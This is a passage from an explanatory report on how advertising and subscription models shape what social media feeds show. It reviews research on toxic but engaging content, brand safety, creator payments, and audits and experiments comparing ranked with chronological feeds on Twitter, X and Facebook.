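*Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) objects that users in the model respond to what they expect later readers to like but ignore what earlier users have done. In its own model, the mix of stories already on the platform affects which ones people pay attention to, and users may ignore some kinds of story altogether. Early events can then have lasting effects, as they can in the popularity model by Germano and colleagues. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) argues that models of this kind treat the ranking software as a single abstract policy, so they can't identify which part of it spreads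 misinformation or what an engineer should change.

### How political advertising could matter

The 2025 chapter adds a second channel, in which political parties are the platform's customers. A platform can charge users a subscription or sell targeted ads. When two parties compete for power, both want to reach persuadable voters, and their demand for ads makes the advertising model more attractive. The targeted ads polarize voters, which in turn polarizes the parties.

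The chapter concludes that if one party dominates, the platform earns more from subscriptions and the effect disappears. This is probably because a few extra votes are worth little to either party when the result isn't in doubt. In an invented example, a platform could earn $10 per user per year from subscriptions or $9 from commercial ads. Two evenly matched parties might add $1 each, bringing ad revenue to $11. If one party is sure to win, the two might spend only 20 cents between them, and subscriptions would earn more.

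The ads between posts could polarize voters even if the feed ranked the posts perfectly fairly, so this problem is separate from the usual complaint about engagement. Competition between parties makes the problem worse, while one-party dominance removes it.

The argument requires political ads to bring in enough money to change a platform's choice of business model. If platforms rely on advertising just as heavily where elections are one-sided, commercial ads alone probably explain the choice. Facebook is free and ad-funded in Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, as well as in countries with close elections. This suggests that political ads seldom determine the business model, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that they sometimes do, because a company may prefer to use one model everywhere.

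### Harmful content that keeps people on the site

A platform might also profit from content that users of every political view would be better off without. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, show how this can happen even when users make no mistakes. They ask what each user gets from the platform if she chooses her time on it, *q*, as well as she can:

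value to the user = the largest possible *u*(*q*, *h*) − *w*(1 + *a*)*q*

Here *u* is her enjoyment, *h* is the fraction of content that is harmful, *w* is what a minute is worth to her elsewhere and *a* is the ad load. Ads work like a price, because she has to sit through them to get the content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, measured about one ad for every eight posts and comments on Facebook. If an ad takes as long to view as a post, ten minutes of posts take a little over eleven minutes to get through.

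Harmful content lowers *u*, so the user is worse off overall. But it can also make the next minute on the platform more valuable to her, and that value determines when she leaves. For example, a thread insulting her party may spoil her evening as soon as she opens it, but each new reply makes her more eager to read the next.

In an invented example, a calm feed gives a user 13 cents' worth of enjoyment per minute at first, and this falls by a tenth of a cent each minute. Her time is worth 10 cents a minute, so she leaves after 30 minutes. Provocative posts make every minute 0.3 cents more absorbing but also upset her at the start, which costs her 15 cents. Advertising earns the company 0.56 cents per minute, as in the first example in this report:

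| | Calm feed | Provocative feed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | 30 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Advertising revenue | 16.8 cents | 18.5 cents |
| Value to the user after the cost of her time | 45 cents | 39 cents |

An ad-funded company would choose the provocative feed, but a company that charged for access would choose the calm one, because the most it could charge is what the session is worth to the user. For simplicity, this comparison ignores that a subscriber wouldn't have to see ads.

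The advertising half again depends on ad prices: a discount of about 9 percent for appearing beside harmful content would wipe out the gain.

In an appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe an exception to the result for subscription platforms. Users may value a platform more when other people spend more time on it, for example because there is more to read. Harmful content that keeps everyone active can then raise what each person will pay, even though they dislike the content. A subscription platform may show such content if it has many users who aren't very sensitive to price. This matters particularly for social media, which people join largely because others are there.

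The appendix also explains why a company might promote hostile posts while deleting some of them. Users never see how the ranking treats a hostile post, but they notice removals, and some enjoy seeing the platform punish people who break the rules. Removal can also increase engagement, so visible moderation is weak evidence that a company has stopped profiting from harmful posts.

The advertising result depends on the assumption that harmful content makes people stay longer. It would fail if users stayed just as long when researchers hid such posts. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, reports an experiment of this kind in which engagement fell, consistent with this assumption. But "harmful" in the model can mean anything that lowers users' enjoyment. A one-sided post that its readers like isn't harmful in this sense, so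 a subscription would give the company no reason to remove it.

### A newspaper test of advertising against subscriptions

The two business models should also reward different news articles. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, tested this at a major European newspaper that sold both ads and subscriptions. They followed every registered user for 40 weeks in the late 2010s, including during a national election. They counted an article as polarizing if it took one political side or used emotional "us versus them" language.

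People who read polarizing articles may differ from those who don't, so Yan and Miller needed changes in what people read that the readers hadn't caused themselves. They used weekly shifts in what editors published, combined with each reader's usual topics. They also used the election, which mattered much more to local readers than to readers in a neighbouring country with the same language.

When editors published more polarizing articles, readers spent more time on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. Around the election, such articles reduced new subscriptions and led more subscribers to cancel. Emotional, us-versus-them articles had the largest effects. These results fit the prediction that content can help advertising but hurt subscriptions.

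But the size of the effect is hard to believe. During the election period, one extra click on an emotionally polarizing article was estimated to cut the chance of subscribing that week by about 1.6 percentage points, but the average chance was only 0.63 percent. A probability can't fall below zero, so the estimate can't hold for the typical reader, and it may reflect an unusual group whose behaviour changed sharply. Yan and Miller also calculate that the subscriptions lost from a polarizing click are worth at least 59 times its advertising revenue, which should be treated with the same caution.

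They also found that readers read more articles from the side opposite their usual leaning when the newspaper published more of them. One would expect the reverse if readers mainly wanted confirmation, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory. But the newspaper was known for covering both sides, so people who dislike that had probably gone elsewhere. Editors also chose nearly everything on the site, so the study can't show how the same readers would behave in a personalised feed.

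### Rival platforms and users who can't stop

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some users ignore the harm that content does to them, unlike users in the models above, who know what is good for them. Two platforms, one of them dominant, compete for these users and for more careful ones. The best outcome for users never occurs. If users leave the dominant platform for its rival, the platforms may respond by showing more harmful content. A regulator who relied only on helping smaller rivals could therefore make feeds worse. Making more users aware of the harm reduces harmful content on both platforms, but may strengthen the dominant one.

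*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) focuses on how a single user makes choices. Platforms usually infer what people want from what they do, but people often act on impulse and may choose things they would not choose on reflection. The company in this model wants to make users better off, but it can observe only their engagement, so it can harm them without meaning to.

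Suppose that viewing a post costs a user 1 cent in time. On a given evening there are ten posts that are worth 3 cents each to her, and all the others are worth nothing. The number of worthless posts she views depends on how strongly the feed tempts her to continue:

| Feed | Posts viewed | Value to the user after the cost of her time |
|---|---|---|
| She stops when the good posts run out | 10 | 20 cents |
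| Mildly tempting | 22 | 8 cents |
| Very tempting | 40 | −10 cents |

This invented example shows why a rise in engagement is ambiguous. Going from 10 posts to 22 looks like a success on the company's dashboard, but the user loses more than half of what she gained from the evening. If the increase had come from 12 more good posts, she would have been 24 cents better off, and the company would have seen the same 22 views.

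The very tempting feed may not last, because on reflection the user would be better off deleting the app. If she did, a company that tracks whether people come back would notice the damage. But the mildly tempting feed leaves her slightly better off than no feed, so she keeps returning, and the company can't detect the problem from retention alone. The higher retention of ranked feeds, which Cunningham describes, is evidence against the idea that ranking mostly traps people in sessions they regret, but users could still be wasting a good deal of time.

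The result requires a gap between what people choose on impulse and what they choose on reflection. If people consistently chose the same posts in advance as they did while scrolling, engagement would be a good guide to what they wanted. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that up to 60 percent of social media users have self-control problems, so the gap seems to be common.

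It is less clear that the gap explains one-sided political feeds. Someone may regret half an hour of celebrity gossip but think half an hour of commentary from her own party was well spent. The platform surveys Cunningham describes suggest that many people feel this way. A company that served what these people want on reflection would still have little reason to show them the other side.

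## Whether provocative content raises revenue, and when advertisers object

Several of these models work only if provocative content keeps people on a site. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2022 by hiding hostile text from people and measuring how their use of social media changed.

The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, who installed a browser extension that tracked what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension only recorded for the first two weeks, then spent six weeks also hiding toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 randomly chosen participants. A classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, and the extension hid anything above 0.3, a score that roughly means three in ten people would call the text toxic. Hiding usually took less than half a second, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. The platforms' software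 couldn't detect the hiding and kept sending these users as much toxic text as before.

The extension hid about 7 percent of items and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent. Compared with the control group, daily use changed as follows:

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −1.3 minutes (9.2%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (6.8%) |
| Ad impressions | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%) | Not measured |
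| Ad clicks | −19% | −20% | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |

The ad counts include the few ads that the extension hid, so the drops in ads come from people scrolling less. The Facebook results are the most convincing. The drop in Twitter ads is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it could easily be chance. The effect on engagement across all three sites is also only borderline significant under a more cautious method of calculating the margins of error. Even the Facebook ad figure depends on a language model that identified ads from the text of posts, and the researchers checked its work on only about 60 examples.

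People posted and liked about as much as before, at least on Twitter. Activity that other users couldn't see, such as scrolling and opening comments, fell most clearly. A ranking based only on likes would therefore miss much of the attention that toxic posts attract.

Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, which offset about four-fifths of the drop in their time on the three platforms. If only one company removes provocative content from its feed, it may lose some of its users' time, much of it to rivals, which gives it a reason to wait for them to act first.

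### What the lost ads were worth

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that Facebook and Twitter lost a combined $440 in ad revenue across all users during the experiment. They used 2022 prices of $6.72 per thousand impressions on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter. At those prices, the loss per treated user was about 1.5 cents a day on Facebook and a tenth of a cent on Twitter.

Across 100 million users, 1.5 cents a day is about $560 million a year. This assumes that the effect would last and apply to everyone, which is doubtful. The participants were heavy desktop users, and the effect was stronger among those who already saw a lot of toxic text.

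The calculation also holds ad prices fixed. If advertisers would pay more to appear in a calmer feed, hiding toxic posts could pay for itself. On these estimates, ad prices would have to rise about 37 percent on Facebook but only 6 percent on Twitter for the platforms to break even.

### Why people click on posts they dislike

The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans, who practised transcribing social media posts. Some saw a hostile post, and others saw a nearly identical one without the hostility. One pair of posts contrasted an obscene insult with "You are very misguided", and the other contrasted hatred of Black people with hatred of Mondays.

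People who saw a hostile post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, compared with an average of 34 percent, even though they earned nothing for it. The racist post accounted for most of this effect, with an increase of 9.4 points. Participants who saw it rated the posts 24 out of 100 for entertainment, compared with 35 among those who saw the Mondays version. Those who saw the racist post also asked for about 62 cents more to transcribe 100 similar posts, though this result disappears in some versions of the analysis. But people found the obscene insult slightly more entertaining than the polite version and asked for no extra money.

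This supports the companion model described earlier, in which content can increase use while making users worse off. Some hostile posts seem to have this effect, but not all.

### Hostile posts and one-sided posts

Hiding toxic text barely changed the topics that people saw. A language model sorted the items into 26 categories, and the share about law, government and politics stayed the same. Participants therefore saw roughly as much politics as before, with less abuse. This strengthens the main result, because a loss of political content can't explain the fall in use.

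The experiment is therefore decent evidence that hostile content raises revenue when ad prices stay fixed, but it doesn't test whether more balanced content lowers it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a 2023 Facebook experiment that comes closer to testing this. Showing people less content from like-minded sources had no effect on how much time they spent on the platform. If that holds generally, a platform could show people more balanced content without losing much revenue, even if reducing hostility would lose a lot.

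Yan and Miller separated emotional language from political stance more carefully in their study of a European newspaper. They used a language model to score 62,801 articles for emotional, us-versus-them language and, separately, for their stance on the economy, globalization and the environment. Only 4.8 percent were highly emotional.

Yan and Miller used outside causes of change in what people read, which economists call instruments. The first was the weekly shift in editors' choices described earlier. Suppose one reader devotes 60 percent of her reading to politics and another 20 percent. If the share of political articles that are emotional rises by 10 points one week, the first reader's expected exposure to them rises by 6 points and the second's by 2. Any difference in how their behaviour changes that week can then be attributed to the articles.

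This fails if the same events affect the two readers in other ways. A financial crisis, for example, might make economic coverage angrier and also bring worried investors to the site. Yan and Miller checked for this in many ways, including testing whether the changes in coverage affected people who weren't reading political articles, and mostly found no sign of it.

One extra emotional article a week raised time on the site by an estimated 12 percent or so, a result that is only just statistically significant. Readers opened more articles but didn't spend longer on each one or visit on more days. A one-sided stance had much less effect, and its effect on time wasn't detectable with any of the six measures of stance.

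A separate classifier, trained on parliamentary speeches, measured political slant. Right-leaning language raised reading time by about 8 percent and left-leaning language lowered it by about 14 percent, but neither effect was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hostility seems to have attracted this newspaper's readers more reliably than taking a side did.

### How an election affected subscriptions

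Yan and Miller found the fall in subscriptions only with their second instrument, the election, for which they compared readers at home with readers abroad. During election week and the week after, the election led home readers to click on an average of 0.15 more emotional articles a week. Their chance of subscribing in a given week fell by about 0.24 percentage points.

The estimate of 1.6 points per click, which seemed too large earlier, comes from dividing 0.24 by 0.15. The election increased clicks by only 0.15 and produced a fall of 0.24 points, which would take the average weekly rate from 0.63 to 0.39 percent. The larger figure assumes the effect stays linear up to one full click, almost seven times the actual increase, so it is better read as a slope than as a forecast of what one more article would do to a typical reader.

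Dividing in this way also attributes the whole fall to emotional articles. Home readers may have put off subscribing because television, social media and the parties were offering plenty of free election coverage. If that caused half the fall, the estimate should be 0.8 points. Yan and Miller argue against this explanation by pointing out that home readers spent more time on the site around the election, and that their subscriptions hadn't been falling relative to those of readers abroad. This evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

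The comparison with advertising adds more assumptions:

- A new subscriber pays $35 a month for an assumed 12 months, or $420.
- A fall of 1.6 percentage points therefore costs $6.72 per click. At the cautious end of the margin of error, a fall of 0.42 points costs $1.76.
- Yan and Miller assume that the extra attention earns between 1 and 3 cents from ads.

Dividing $1.76 by 3 cents and by 1 cent gives their range of 59 to 176 times. The range is wide only because of the ad revenue, which they assumed rather than measured. Subscriptions plausibly still matter more, since a subscriber is worth thousands of times as much as an ad impression. But the ratio applies to two weeks around an election at a respected newspaper, and a free social media platform has no subscription to lose when a user gets annoyed.

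Editors could easily miss the problem, since in the raw data people who clicked on more polarizing articles were also more likely to subscribe. This is presumably because keen readers click on more articles of every kind and subscribe more often.

### Whether people avoid the other side

Yan and Miller also measured how strongly readers responded when the newspaper published more from the opposing side. For each percentage-point increase in that supply, the opposing side's share of the articles a reader read rose by 1.6 points on the economy, 1.2 on globalization and 2.6 on the environment.

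These figures don't show that readers sought out opposing views, because Yan and Miller measured supply as a share of all articles but reading as a share only of articles that took a side. A reader who picked articles at random could therefore also show a rise of more than one point. The results suggest that readers didn't systematically avoid the other side. But the response came mainly from people whose reading was already balanced, which limits how much extra supply can affect one-sided readers. Readers also didn't read fewer articles from their own side.

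Social media users seem less interested in the middle. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, collected links to news sites from political posts during the 2020 and 2024 US elections. They covered Facebook, Twitter/X, YouTube, Reddit, Bluesky and Truth Social, and took each site's political leaning from the ratings service Media Bias/Fact Check. For each group of sources they calculated

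ratio = share of all engagement ÷ share of all links

If centrist sources make up 20 percent of links but get 10 percent of the likes, comments and shares, their ratio of engagement share to link share is 0.5. Di Martino and colleagues shuffled the political labels 1,000 times for each platform to see how large a gap chance could produce.

On every platform except Truth Social, centrist sources got less engagement than their share of links would predict. Partisan sources generally got more. The advantage went to the right on Facebook and the left on Reddit, and on YouTube it switched from the right in 2020 to the left in 2024.

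This is some of the most direct evidence that centrist sources are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show why. The data count links but don't show how many people saw them. If ranking put partisan links in front of more people, they would collect more likes even if each viewer was no more likely to react. A single outlet can also dominate the totals, as Fox News did on YouTube in 2020 with 49 percent of all engagement. A centrist source isn't necessarily a balanced one. Low engagement also doesn't prove low revenue, because someone might read a centrist report to the end and see all its ads without clicking "like".

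### When advertisers leave

Advertisers can cut off ad revenue from provocative content by refusing to appear beside it, though creators may find other income. In early 2017, The Times of London reported that ads from well-known brands were running with extremist videos on YouTube. Within weeks, the British government, Marks & Spencer, AT&T and many others had suspended some or all of their advertising there. YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could carry ads. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2025) cites research in which creators responded by putting more effort into Patreon, where fans pay them directly.

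Facebook faced a larger boycott in July 2020, when more than 1,000 companies joined a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit. Its revenue for that quarter was still 22 percent higher than a year earlier, because millions of smaller advertisers stayed.

Twitter depended more on big brands. After Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, labelled it "high-risk", and luxury brands such as Balenciaga paused their ads or left. IBM, Apple, Disney and others halted advertising in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. illumin, an advertising technology company, reported an estimate that this would cost X up to $75 million by the end of the year.

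Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite average Twitter ad prices of $1.75 per thousand impressions in 2022, $0.68 in 2023 and $2.23 in 2024. They take the recovery as a sign that advertisers may not react very strongly to toxic content. But the price fell by 61 percent between 2022 and 2023, and their experiment implies that a fall of about 6 percent would cancel Twitter's gain from toxic posts. The 2023 fall had many possible causes besides toxicity, including Musk's own behaviour. The recovery is equally hard to interpret, since 2024 was a US election year and a higher price per ad doesn't mean that X sold as many ads.

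Leaving a platform also became legally riskier for advertisers. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several companies, alleging an illegal boycott, and the federation closed its brand safety group within days. In June 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on condition that they didn't coordinate with others to steer ads away from publishers because of their politics. Individual advertisers could still choose where their ads ran.

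Many advertisers don't know what their ads appear beside. They usually buy an audience through an automated auction, and software places the ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which advertisers were unaware of misinformation near their ads. This may be why pressure from advertisers tends to come in bursts, after a newspaper or campaign group publicises the problem, and why ordinary hostile posts may have little effect on ad prices. Advertisers do seem to care about the context when they know it, since Madio and Quinn cite research showing that they are then willing to bid more.

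### When a platform would remove content for advertisers

Madio and Quinn model a platform that earns money only from ads and decides how much "unsafe" content to remove. Unsafe here means content that is legal but harms the reputation of brands appearing on the platform. The two sides get:

- advertiser's benefit = *rn* − *λθ* − *p*
- user's benefit = *u* + *φθ* − *γa*

An advertiser reaches *n* users and earns *r* from each, pays the ad price *p*, and suffers reputational harm *λ* for each unit of unsafe content *θ* left on the platform. A user gets *u* from safe content and sees *a* ads, with *γ* measuring how much each one bothers her. *φ* is positive if she enjoys unsafe content and negative if she dislikes it.

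When users dislike unsafe content, removing it attracts both users and advertisers, so the platform has a reason to remove at least some. When users enjoy it, removal makes the platform safer for brands but drives away part of the audience. For example, if removing some hostile posts would drive away 100,000 users, each worth 2 cents to an advertiser, the advertiser would lose $2,000 in sales. It would prefer removal only if the posts would do more than $2,000 of damage to its reputation. If the damage is smaller, the platform leaves the posts up, and the advertiser is better off too.

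If moderation is expensive, a platform removes more content as the reputational harm to advertisers grows, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it removes less and compensates advertisers with lower ad prices. Competition between platforms for users' attention also tends to weaken moderation, because losing users becomes more costly.

The platform can also remove too much. This happens when users hardly care about the unsafe content but advertisers care a lot. Many users may hardly care about much ordinary political news.

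Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, leave advertisers' reputations out of their main model. Their platform moderates only to attract users. Each user has a level of extremeness *x* between 0 and 1, posts content at that level and dislikes seeing anything more extreme. If the platform removes all content above a cutoff *y*, a user below the cutoff gets

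benefit = *αx* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2

The first term is her enjoyment of posting, which is greater for extreme users, and *v* is her basic enjoyment of reading. The last term is the unpleasantness of all the posts more extreme than her own. Users leave if their own posts would be removed.

An ad-funded platform wants as many users as possible, while a subscription platform also cares how much each will pay. With *v* = 0.32, their formulas give:

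| Extreme users' enjoyment of posting | Ad-funded platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| Low (*α* = 0.2) | Removes the most extreme 20% and keeps everyone else | Removes the most extreme 54% and keeps everyone else |
| High (*α* = 0.6) | The same | Removes nothing, and only the most extreme 34% pay to join |

Charging users could produce either a very clean platform or a very extreme one, depending on who is willing to pay. Advertising leads to something in between. Among 103 platforms, Liu and colleagues found only two with no moderation, and both relied on subscriptions. This is consistent with subscriptions allowing extreme platforms, but two cases aren't much evidence. But an ad-funded platform may not benefit from better detection software, because more accurate removal can reduce its number of users.

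### A reward for avoiding politics

Neither model distinguishes between the political left and right. Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude partisan content, because their model only works if users agree on which posts are more extreme. Whether pressure from advertisers helps balanced content therefore depends on what the advertisers object to.

Early brand safety tools flagged any page that contained certain words, regardless of context, so a careful explainer about abortion law or a sober report on a shooting could be flagged along with an abusive rant. Newer services are more sophisticated but still unreliable. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared several providers' ratings of articles from reputable news sites, in categories such as violence, crime and sexual content, and found that the providers often disagreed. Editors therefore can't count on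 earning more by handling a difficult subject with care, because another provider may still mark the article as unsafe.

In this invented example, advertisers normally pay $10 per thousand readers, but only $4 for content they consider risky:

| What advertisers avoid | Sports report, 10,000 readers | Fair political report, 10,000 readers | Hostile political report, 15,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
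| Nothing | $100 | $100 | $150 |
| All politics | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Hostile content only | $100 | $100 | $60 |

If advertisers avoid all politics, the hostile report still earns one and a half times as much as the fair one, and the publisher's best response is to write about sport. Fair reporting earns more than hostile reporting only if advertisers can tell the two apart. Even then, a polite but one-sided report with 12,000 readers would earn $120, more than the fair one.

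Facebook's cuts to political content after 2021 resemble the case in the second row, though advertisers were probably only one reason for them. So far, brand safety seems to have given companies a fairly good reason to limit hostility and politics, but very little reason to favour political balance.

### Paying creators for engagement

Some platforms share revenue with creators, so ranking and advertisers' rules also affect what creators earn. YouTube gives creators a share of the ad revenue from their videos, but videos it considers unsuitable for most advertisers earn little or nothing from ads. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (2024) found that more toxic YouTube videos tended to have fewer likes and fewer "monetisation cues", visible signs that a creator is making money, such as affiliate links. This suggests that controversy is often a poor way to earn a living on YouTube. But the finding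 is a correlation, and the cues don't show how much a video earned.

In July 2023, X began paying some of its subscribers a share of the revenue from ads shown among the replies to their posts. A post that started a long argument could therefore earn more than one that people liked without replying. That October, Musk said that posts corrected by Community Notes, X's user-written fact-checks, would no longer earn money. This discouraged some false posts, but a one-sided post with accurate facts could still earn as much as before.

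Payments like these can reward the same shortcuts as engagement ranking. Immorlica and colleagues point out that Twitter's ranking treated a repost with an added comment the same as a plain repost. A writer can easily get more commented reposts by being offensive, because people repost offensive content to criticise it, whereas getting more plain reposts takes better content. If pay also depends on total engagement, the offensive writer gets a larger audience and more money.

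In late 2024 X stopped basing its payments to creators on ads in replies and began basing them on engagement from its paying subscribers. An advertiser that refused to appear near a hostile post could still reduce X's revenue, but no longer directly reduced what the post's author earned.

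## What engagement ranking showed people on Facebook, Twitter and X

Advertising can make provocative posts profitable, but that doesn't prove that ranking shows people more of them. To check, researchers have compared platforms' ranked feeds with chronological ones in two ways.

In an audit, researchers collect the ranked and chronological feeds for the same user at about the same time. The user follows the same accounts in both, so any difference comes from the software, which may have reordered posts, hidden some or added others from accounts the user doesn't follow. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to the ranked feed and others to the chronological one, wait several weeks and compare the groups' behaviour and opinions. An audit is better for finding out what the software selects, but only an experiment can measure how that selection affects people over time.

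Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that neither method measures changes in what politicians and publishers post. Both methods also fail to capture some of ranking's influence on whom people follow. If a user follows an account because the ranked feed recommended it, that account's posts appear in her chronological feed too.

### Twitter's own test in 2020

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group, which had nearly 2 million daily users, to measure how ranking changed the reach of political tweets between April and August 2020. Most of them worked at Twitter. They counted a tweet as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second, and defined

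amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 6 percent of ranked-feed users and 4 percent of chronological-feed users, for example, their amplification is 50 percent.

The test covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six of the countries it helped the main party on the right more than the main party on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In the UK, it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference could have been due to chance.

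Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the UK's Conservatives were in government and Canada's were in opposition. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

But Huszár and colleagues detected no difference between parties when they looked at individual politicians. Both results can be true, because a party's reach counts each user only once, even if they see several of its politicians. In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 users to 200. In the chronological feed, no user sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 200 users. In the ranked feed, 100 users see both left-wing politicians, but nobody sees both right-wing ones. Ranking therefore increases the left-wing party's reach by 50 percent, to 300 users, and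 the right-wing party's by 100 percent, to 400. The left-wing party would have reason to complain of unequal treatment, even though ranking amplified every politician equally.

They also examined tweets that linked to about 6 million news articles. Using one service's ratings of political bias, partisan sources got more amplification than centrist ones, and the right got marginally more than the left. Some details differed with a second service's ratings, but neutral sources still got less amplification than most others. Earlier, Di Martino and colleagues couldn't tell whether links to centrist sources got little engagement because few people saw them. On Twitter in 2020, ranking does seem to have boosted such links less, although the differences were modest.

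The true effects were probably larger than these figures, because users with the chronological feed still saw tweets that ranked-feed users had found and retweeted. The test couldn't show why ranking favoured the right.

### Facebook during the 2020 election

Some critics had suggested that Facebook could reduce polarization by returning to a chronological feed, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. Meta's researchers started a partnership with academics in 2020 that tested this, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. A team led by Andrew Guess moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months around the US election. The users spent less time on both Facebook and Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

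According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil content than its ranked feed, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But it also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have increased uncivil content while reducing political content and some unreliable material.

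The chronological feed had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes or on polarization.

The result for untrustworthy sources is the most disputed. Around the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. It made 63 of these "break-glass" changes during the experiment, and the original article didn't report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* argues that they reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the comparison group, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

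This is a serious objection to any general claim about Facebook's ranking, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Facebook was adjusting for an emergency. If the normal ranking would have shown more false stories, it might also have affected attitudes differently, though it isn't clear in which direction. The episode also suggests Facebook could reduce misinformation through ranking when it wanted to.

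Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested something closer to balanced exposure. They first analyzed Facebook's data on all its active adult US users. The median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7 percent from the opposing side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side, a smaller share than the term "echo chamber" suggests. Only about 7 percent of the median user's feed was political.

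For the experiment, they recruited 23,377 users and gave half of them a feed that ranked everything from like-minded sources much lower. Over three months, the average feeds looked like this:

| Share of what people saw | Normal ranking | Like-minded sources ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| From their own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
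| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Exposure became more balanced, but more of the freed space went to sources in the middle than to the opposing side. People also resisted the change somewhat, becoming more likely to engage with each post they saw from their own side and less likely to engage with each one from the other side.

Time on Facebook didn't fall measurably, but the number of posts people saw on a typical day fell from 267 to 255. If one item in every ten is an ad, ad impressions would fall by about 4.5 percent, so more balanced exposure may have a small cost.

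None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed, including affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. The dispute over emergency changes matters less here, because both groups had a ranked feed and the changes presumably reached both.

The experiment measured the politics of sources, not of posts, so a conservative uncle's fishing photos counted as exposure to the other side for his liberal niece. Since most feeds contain so little politics, it isn't surprising that changing the mix of sources for three months didn't change people's views of the parties. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that people may respond more to an increase in like-minded content than to a decrease.

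### Angry political tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an audit of the tweets themselves. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users, who took part 1,730 times in total and produced the ratings that Immorlica and colleagues used. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and at the same time the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from.

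| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Ranking clearly favoured angry and hostile tweets. But more than half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were already angry, so much of the anger came from accounts that people had chosen to follow. (The ranking may have influenced some of those choices in earlier years.)

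After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the opposing side and slightly better about their own. They reported these feelings immediately after each tweet, so the effect may have disappeared by the next day.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so what people engage with and what they say they want differ most clearly in politics. This seems to conflict with Cunningham's report that users often answered fairly positively when platforms asked about partisan and other sensitive content.

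The kinds of tweets people rejected may resolve the conflict. Milli and colleagues took each person's roughly 20 tweets and picked the 10 that the person most wanted to see. This produced the calmer feed described earlier, but almost all of the drop in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the opposing side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

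A small change to this ranking avoided the problem. When several tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues ranked the less hostile ones higher instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets people saw without showing them more tweets from their own side.

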